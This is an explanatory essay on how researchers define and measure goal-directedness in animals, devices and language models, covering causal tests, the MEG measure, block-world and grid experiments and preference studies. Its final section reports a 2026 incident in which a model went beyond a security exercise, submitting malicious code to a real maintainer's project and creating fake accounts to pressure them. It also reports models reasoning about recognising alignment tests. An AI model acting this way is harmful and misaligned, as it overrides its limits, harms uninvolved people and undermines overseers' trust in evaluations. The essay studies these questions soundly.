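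A random policy can't be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of other policies. If a mouse tosses a coin to choose left or right, its chance of success is the average of the chances for going left and going right. One of those chances must be at least as high as the average.

The framework also ignores how a system represents what it believes. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without having considered that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. In a teleo-environment, the two count as the same belief because they describe the same state of the world. McGregor and colleagues note that such differences in representation seem important for explaining a system's delays and errors.

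### Requiring beliefs to update

Requiring beliefs to change sensibly as new information arrives might rule out the empty interpretations. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, had already developed such a requirement for systems whose internal states are known. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states of a hidden world, and includes a model of how that world produces the system's inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old state's belief and that input. If the old belief had ruled out the input, any new belief is allowed.

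One example is a machine that stores a single number k, adding 1 for each "plus" input and subtracting 1 for each "minus". An observer can interpret the machine as trying to work out whether a coin lands on plus 75% or 25% of the time. Under this interpretation, k represents odds of 3^k to 1 in favour of 75%. At k = 2 the odds are 9 to 1. Another plus raises k to 3 and the odds to 27 to 1, which is the correct change because a plus is three times as likely with a 75% coin as with a 25% coin.

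This requirement rules out some interpretations. If noise can move a machine from any state to any other, whatever the input, then every state could follow a given input. Every state would therefore have to stand for the same updated belief, and nobody could interpret the machine as learning anything. But many machines still have several interpretations. A machine that counts pluses and minuses separately can be interpreted as estimating the coin's bias on a continuous scale, or as choosing between the same two coins. The beliefs can also be consistent but wrong, for example if there is no coin.

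Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals and actions. Their interpretation requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for which the system's states stand for properly updated beliefs and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. Their example is based on a decision problem from 1978 with a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for its confidence that the hidden world is in a particular one of two conditions. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. They propose calling a system together with such an interpretation an agent.

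Unlike Dennett's test, theirs does not compare rival explanations. A simple thermostat passes, because one can interpret its "on" state as certainty that the room is cold and its "off" state as certainty that it is warm, with a reward for heating the room only when it is cold. But the test requires exact Bayesian updating, so a mouse that updates only approximately would fail under the interpretation most people would find natural.

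When the observer considers only behaviour, requiring consistency excludes nothing. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then whatever happens next, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the observer must update the system's supposed beliefs as if the system had also learned that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. Because of this peculiarity, they call the update value-laden filtering.

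Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9, which puts it in world X, and otherwise it enters world Y. Its sensors give the same readings in both. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Choosing A leaves the total chance of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. The best policy is therefore to act as though the system were in Y, even though ordinary updating makes X nine times as likely. Similarly, someone who posts a second copy of an important letter is planning for the case in which the first got lost.

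An observer who prefers ordinary updating can get it by changing the interpretation so that success can occur only once. Either way, every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, and the attributed beliefs can always update consistently from there, so every pattern of behaviour meets the requirement.

Limits on the system change this picture. In one version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a motorway has endless identical exits, and a driver with no memory wants to turn off at the second. Always turning off fails, and so does always continuing. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. The only optimal policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit. The driver's supposed beliefs can't update either, because a driver who knew they had passed the first exit would certainly take the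 next. Random behaviour therefore needn't count against a system like the bacterium, whose tumbles may suit a cell that can remember very little. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits will help explain why some interpretations are more natural than others.

### Can simplicity restore a boundary?

McGregor and colleagues call their result on deterministic policies a kind of no-go theorem, and say that the method of Orseau and colleagues has to overcome it. If every deterministic policy is the only best way to pursue some goal given some beliefs, then being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. Philosophers who use the intentional stance as a test of real agency face the same difficulty. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that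 if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, that is at least good evidence that they are intentional agents. This can be right only if "useful" means more than that some interpretation fits.

Attributing beliefs and goals to a system is more meaningful when it simplifies the system's description. The rigged world in the proof contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing that world takes longer than describing the policy and predicts nothing extra. A robot that twitches in a fixed pattern can be described in one line as a device, and adding that it believes any other twitch would be fatal only makes the description longer. By contrast, naming the goal does shorten the description of a path to a distant balloon. McGregor and colleagues accept that some interpretations are better than others but say their framework can't yet rank them. They doubt that the rigged kind would ever be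 much use in explaining a real agent.

But a description's length depends on the language, a problem that also affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting devices and goals by program length, as AIXI weights environments. A device could then be a program that contains a general-purpose planner and a goal. This program is longer than the goal's program only by the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of "agent" cannot exceed a fixed limit, however long one watches the system. Each bit in the planner's length doubles this limit, and the number of bits depends on the programming language.

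Penalizing devices for computing time as well would count heavily against any device that plans internally. The agent explanation has no such penalty for its planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This adjustment may be sensible, but the observer decides how large it should be.

Predictive gain also depends on who is predicting. Someone with a copy of AlphaGo's network can run it and predict every move exactly. Assuming that AlphaGo wants to win only narrows the possibilities to good moves, and only for someone who can recognise a good move. Dennett could reply that the person with the copy, like the Martian, has missed the pattern. This is a fair point about explanation, but it means prediction alone doesn't decide the matter. MacDermott and colleagues avoid having to choose a rival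 predictor by using random guessing as the baseline, while Abel and colleagues treat agency itself as relative to an observer's choices.

This approach therefore seems unable to give us a sharply defined class of agents. We can still compare particular explanations, and those comparisons can have definite answers. Moving the magenta balloon, like moving the mouse's cheese, would help show whether the triangle is pursuing the balloon or only reacting to the square in front of it, without our first having to settle what an agent is.

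## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Moving the mouse's cheese is an informative experiment because it changes what the mouse's actions lead to. Causal diagrams make such experiments precise. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. For the mouse on the icy floor, one arrow runs from its choice of left or right to the square where it ends up, and another from that square to whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square may change whether it gets the cheese, but not which way it chose to go.

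### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the diagram, which gives each variable a mechanism that sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the probability that it ends up on the side it chose, which was 0.75. The mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right, which was 0.9. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. If the mouse is an agent, its policy should depend on the other two mechanisms, because they determine what its choice leads to.

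To check this, an experimenter changes one mechanism and holds the other fixed. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time. Choosing left now gives it a 70% chance of cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese switches to left, and the experimenter draws an arrow from the slipperiness to the policy. Moving the cheese to the left also makes the mouse switch, so the experimenter draws a second arrow from the cheese's location to the policy. The experimenter keeps each change in place over many runs so that the mouse can learn about it, then records the policy once it has settled.

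Further experiments show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice, because position was only a means to cheese, while one that likes the right-hand square itself keeps adjusting. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so it can't be a means to anything else there. The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds to the cheese's location because of what its choice can achieve. If so, the mouse should stop responding to the location when its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

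An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. The variable whose mechanism it leaves is a utility, and the variable whose mechanism it enters is a decision. A diagram without terminal arrows contains no agent. The checks give a yes-or-no answer because any change in the policy, however small, is enough to produce an arrow.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every intervention and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic rule. Different agents must also have different utilities. If a person and a robot have the same utility, as in some designs for robot assistants, the procedure merges them into a single agent.

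The test can be useful even as a thought experiment. A system that recommends content may push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed safeguard rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such models to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the policy trained on it. By the causal test, the system may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

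Like the thermostat, many trained AI systems fail the test because their policy no longer changes after training. The training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work, Ryan Carey doubted that there are right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen.

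Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. It therefore inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its from its designers. He hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt without going back to the process that made them. Until someone does, whether a useful device counts as an agent will almost always depend on whether the observer includes its maker in the system.

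Roman Leventov objected in another comment that the division into variables and mechanisms is arbitrary. People can change their policy after a single event, for example, so a policy need not stay fixed within a run. Everitt answered that the experiment's main value is conceptual, because knowing that someone could run it in principle makes the idea of an agent clearer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still uses the rewired thermostat to show what an agent needs beyond a fixed response, but treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as work for mathematicians to do.

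Adaptation could also come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. For example, a person who feels cold adapts quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. The researchers do not combine these three measures into one score.

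### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues developed in 2024 scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, without a separate layer of mechanisms. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example there is no ice. A mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it or away from it. The calculation has four steps:

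1. Choose a decision variable, a target variable and a utility function on the target. Here the decision is the mouse's move and the target is whether it gets the cheese. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1.
2. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. A mouse that always goes left and a mouse that tosses a coin both average 0, but only the coin-tosser qualifies, because wanting cheese doesn't explain a preference for left. To average 0.6, a mouse must reach the cheese 80% of the time. The most random way to do so is to approach it with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on.
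3. Pick the policy from step 2 that best predicts what the mouse actually does. The score for a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's moves. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is 0.8, which scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

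The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but based on natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats. The right policy predicts a mouse that always goes to the cheese with certainty, which scores 0 in step 3, so its goal-directedness is 0.69. In symbols,

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(a | h) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here *m* ranges over the policies from step 2, *a* is the action the system takes given the information *h*, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the behaviour of its actual policy π.

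A formula simplifies finding the policies in step 2. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β, called the rationality parameter, is 0 for random behaviour and grows without limit as behaviour approaches the optimum. For the 80% mouse, β is ln 2. A similar formula holds for Markov decision processes, so a computer can find the policies by adjusting β instead of searching through every policy.

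The score also measures the evidence that the mouse is seeking cheese. Each run with the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of the best cheese-seeking policy over random movement, so ten runs multiply them by 1,024. Ten runs with the 80% mouse typically multiply them by about 7. Longer tasks provide more evidence, which makes it hard to compare scores between tasks of different lengths.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties:

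- Scale invariance: multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. A cruder method that fixed β at 1 would lack this property. It would predict the perfect mouse with an average score of −0.13 if cheese were worth 1 and its absence −1, but −0.018 if someone doubled both numbers.
- Bounds: the score runs from zero, for uniformly random choices, to the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options, for a policy that is the only optimal one.
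- No goal-directedness without causal influence: if the decisions cannot affect the target, the score is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so step 2 yields only random guessing.

The first property allows multiplication by −1, which turns seeking into avoiding. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow, using a measure that can be negative. Someone checking whether an AI system protects private data or leaks it would need the sign.

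### When nobody knows the goal

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can try every function in a class and keep the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and train it to predict the behaviour as well as possible.

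The score depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target includes the system's own actions, Rohin Shah's construction gives every deterministic policy the maximum score, so there is little point in measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it produces. If the target leaves out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

An observer doesn't always need to look far ahead. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its highest score for utility functions on tomorrow's state is at least as high as its highest score for those on next week's.

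Two experiments tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its move would take it. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. One experiment enlarged the goal and used an optimal policy for each size. The other made a good policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones.

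| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores for the actual reward mostly fall as the goal gets larger, because more policies reach an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better. The first row has a lower number in the last column because the search doesn't always find the best utility function.

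The score drops from 37.8 to 2.4 even though the second policy still follows a good plan for nine moves in ten. This is probably because the policies in step 2 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the second policy's random moves are just as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. For the same policy, the search found a different utility function that scored 26.1, so the utility function with the highest score may not be the one that produced the behaviour.

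The measure also depends on the situations the system acts in. The mouse that has only learned to go right scores 0.69 while the cheese stays on the right, the same as a cheese-seeker, but its score falls to 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. For future work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with interventions like Kenton's, which might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in familiar conditions.

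### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

The philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard raise several objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They first argue that in a grid with no cheese, no strategy is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese, and any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But the definition gives every such mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal because none of them provides any evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese. A mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there may well want it, and adding cheese would test this.

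They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the theorem about causal influence may not cover this case, because one could draw the diagram so that different moves lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof still applies, because the score is zero whenever every policy has the same expected utility, however one draws the diagram.

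Goals that differ only in detail are a more serious problem. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. If two goals rank the outcomes in the same way in every situation tested, the measure cannot distinguish them. An experimenter can swap the cheese for an olive to test whether the mouse wants cheese or any food, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an earlier result that experiments can in principle identify a goal, provided that the agent maximises utility perfectly, generalises perfectly to new environments and sees the whole state, and that the observer can design those environments. Real systems rarely meet all these conditions. A few experiments therefore cannot establish which goal a system has out of all the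 possible ones, but an evaluator can still compare two goals that predict different behaviour.

In the last example, two mice can smell the cheese and watch each other while they move. If mouse B sees mouse A walking away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and B's best move depends on which. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that each mouse's decision affects the other's, which creates a loop in the diagram, and MEG requires a diagram without loops. Part of the difficulty is that the mice move at the same time while also responding to each other's moves. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop between their moves disappears. One could then treat B's policy as part of A's environment and calculate a score for A, but the score might change if A met a different partner.

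Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanisms, so their diagrams can show two policies that depend on each other. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards, when the agents can no longer adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to interventions that only some agents can see. These methods can represent the two mice, but they do not measure how goal-directed each one is. If the mice share the cheese equally and have no other goal, Kenton's procedure would count them as one agent. Working out how the mice should respond to each other also becomes much harder as the number of possible decisions grows, so this objection still applies to any system that has to anticipate what others will do.

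MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internals might eventually reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this too. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into groups and never acted.

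Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. This is too strong in one respect, because the definition gives a single number once researchers agree on the decision, the target, the utility functions and the environment. But the definition doesn't specify those choices, so one researcher may give a system a high score and another a low one without either making a mistake.

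## Testing language models for goals

Giving a language model a task settles which goal to test for, but if the model does poorly, it is still hard to tell whether it is pursuing the goal weakly or lacks the ability. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to do so by measuring each model's abilities separately.

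### Ability and effort

Their experiments took place in a simulated world of toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It isn't told their heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical error of about 10%. In a separate test, its only job is to estimate the height of one block. The researchers take the errors from the separate test, add them to the true heights in the tower task, and work out which two blocks the model would have chosen if it had measured just as carefully there. The score is

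goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

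In a second task, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it must build those towers while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. The last task combines all the others, and the heights are unknown.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score, but seemed to fall slightly short of it on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing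 so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given specification, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them.

The longer transcripts of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap.

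It is less clear whether the gap is a lack of goal-directedness. The method assumes that the model knows how to combine the steps, which the transcripts mostly support, and that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. It also scores only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be successfully pursuing brevity. The scores are also dated, because newer models have replaced all eight models tested. The experiment left out models trained to reason at length because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

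### A blurred map and a useless key

A system can also fail because it represents its situation incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues examined how a model internally represents its situation. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with the whole grid shown in the prompt. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring certain directions.

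The next maps included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. On a third map, with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time.

As in Kenton's coin-toss experiment with the cheese, an agent that collects something purely as a means should stop being drawn to it once it is no longer useful. The model was still drawn to the key after it stopped being useful, though much less than before. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully override this association.

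To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, small models that read its internal activity, to identify what was on each square. The better probe got about 70 to 75% of squares right. Even on the largest grids, that probe's best estimates of the model's position and the goal's were less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls. The model seems to represent the grid only approximately.

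The map that probes recovered was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards, but their accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For runs of five moves or more, probes did better using activity from before reasoning, though they still got the first five moves right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Apparently the model starts with a rough map and a rough plan, then uses reasoning to turn them into a decision about its next move.

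The decoded maps also give a new way to judge mistakes. On average across grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than from not pursuing the goal. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any wrong map will make some errors look correct by chance, and the real grid still accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%).

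The probes found a map in the model's activity, but nobody has shown that the model chooses its moves using the information at the places where the probes read it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* calls for interventions that distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of a goal. In a preliminary attempt, Arghal and colleagues overwrote the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. Overwriting a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map did not change its moves.

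### Do models have preferences of their own?

In the grid and the block world, the goal comes from the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also have preferences that nobody gave them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

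To turn the choices into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict choices that the researchers held back, the closer the model is to having one consistent ranking.

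Larger models had more consistent preferences. If preferences were random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, in which x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Their preferences over lotteries also came closer to expected utility, and when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

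The format of the questions partly produced these results, however. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't decline to compare, so the kind of preferential gap Thornley describes would look like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues took growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but to tell a gap from indifference they would have needed Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option. Averaging over both orders of the options also makes a model that always answers "A" look perfectly indifferent, when it is responding to the layout of the question.

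Other studies measure that kind of sensitivity directly. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about taste in films, cites findings that models' scores for cultural values vary widely with format and phrasing, and that reversing the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. It addresses this by combining many comparisons, as Mazeika does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a different explanation, that one model's repeated choices may mix several rankings. If so, the average ranking could look orderly even though it produced none of the individual answers.

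In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should need $10 to be indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The models' answers broke such rules often enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this doesn't contradict Mazeika's result, but it is a reason to be wary of reading precise exchange rates into a model's answers.

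### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a stable ranking could be only a habit of answering questions in a certain way. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the choice experiment with options about political policies and about saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found is not limited to models from early 2025.

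Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes.

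| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models did not write detectably better for outcomes they had ranked near the top than for those near the bottom. The first row is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The other rows make this result informative because they show that the models could write better when urged to and that the judges could tell. A harmful outcome also made the writing worse, so the models did not simply ignore what winning would lead to.

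A person who prefers one charity to another might also write equally good essays for both. Preferences would be more worrying if they affected which actions a model chooses, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Consistent choices can therefore help predict a model's other choices, but they don't show that it will work towards what it ranks highly.

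### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model's failures can also be evidence of whether it pursues a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being erratic. It splits their errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 and a model that answers 3 or −3 with equal probability both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The study found that variance's share of the error grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and that larger models were not reliably less erratic.

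That counts against the view that every failure of a capable model comes from pursuing a hidden goal, but it doesn't identify goals. A broken thermostat errs in the same direction every time without pursuing anything, while an agent with a fixed goal may reach it through different steps on each run. Such an agent looks inconsistent if the experimenter scores its steps rather than the outcome.

### The security incidents of 2026

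In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise with internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

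During the run, the model called its targets "personas". If it believed they were part of the exercise, it had a false belief and perhaps no bad goal. It is hard to infer both beliefs and goals from the same behaviour, but AISI could investigate them in a way that isn't possible with a mouse. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers could edit the summary and rerun the episode with simulated tools and no internet access.

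Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue and, separately, asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, the model already answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

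So the false belief can't be the whole explanation. Changing the information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the answers were a poor guide to whatever was controlling the actions. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued while saying, when asked, that the attack would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

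Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's reasoning as "motivated". For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers think the most likely motive is finishing the task.

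That is plausible, but the replay doesn't establish it. If the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, attacking their project was also less likely to lead to the data, so a system that took in the clarifications and cared only about the data would have had some reason to look elsewhere. The model's persistence could equally come from a tendency to carry on with whatever plan the summary contains. A sharper test would be to make it plain to the model that the attack could not reach the data, and see whether it dropped the attack.

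A second experiment measured how common the behaviour was across 100 simulated exercises. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the explanation that appeared most often in its reasoning when it stopped short.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
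| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows both have a rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its rate may reflect its abilities rather than its goals.

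The improvement in newer Anthropic models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while its successors' reasoning did so far more often. The successors may have behaved better because they are better aligned or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained statements that its tools' results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently with real results. All of this evidence comes from security exercises, and much of it relies on what the models wrote about themselves.

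### Who was trying to do what?

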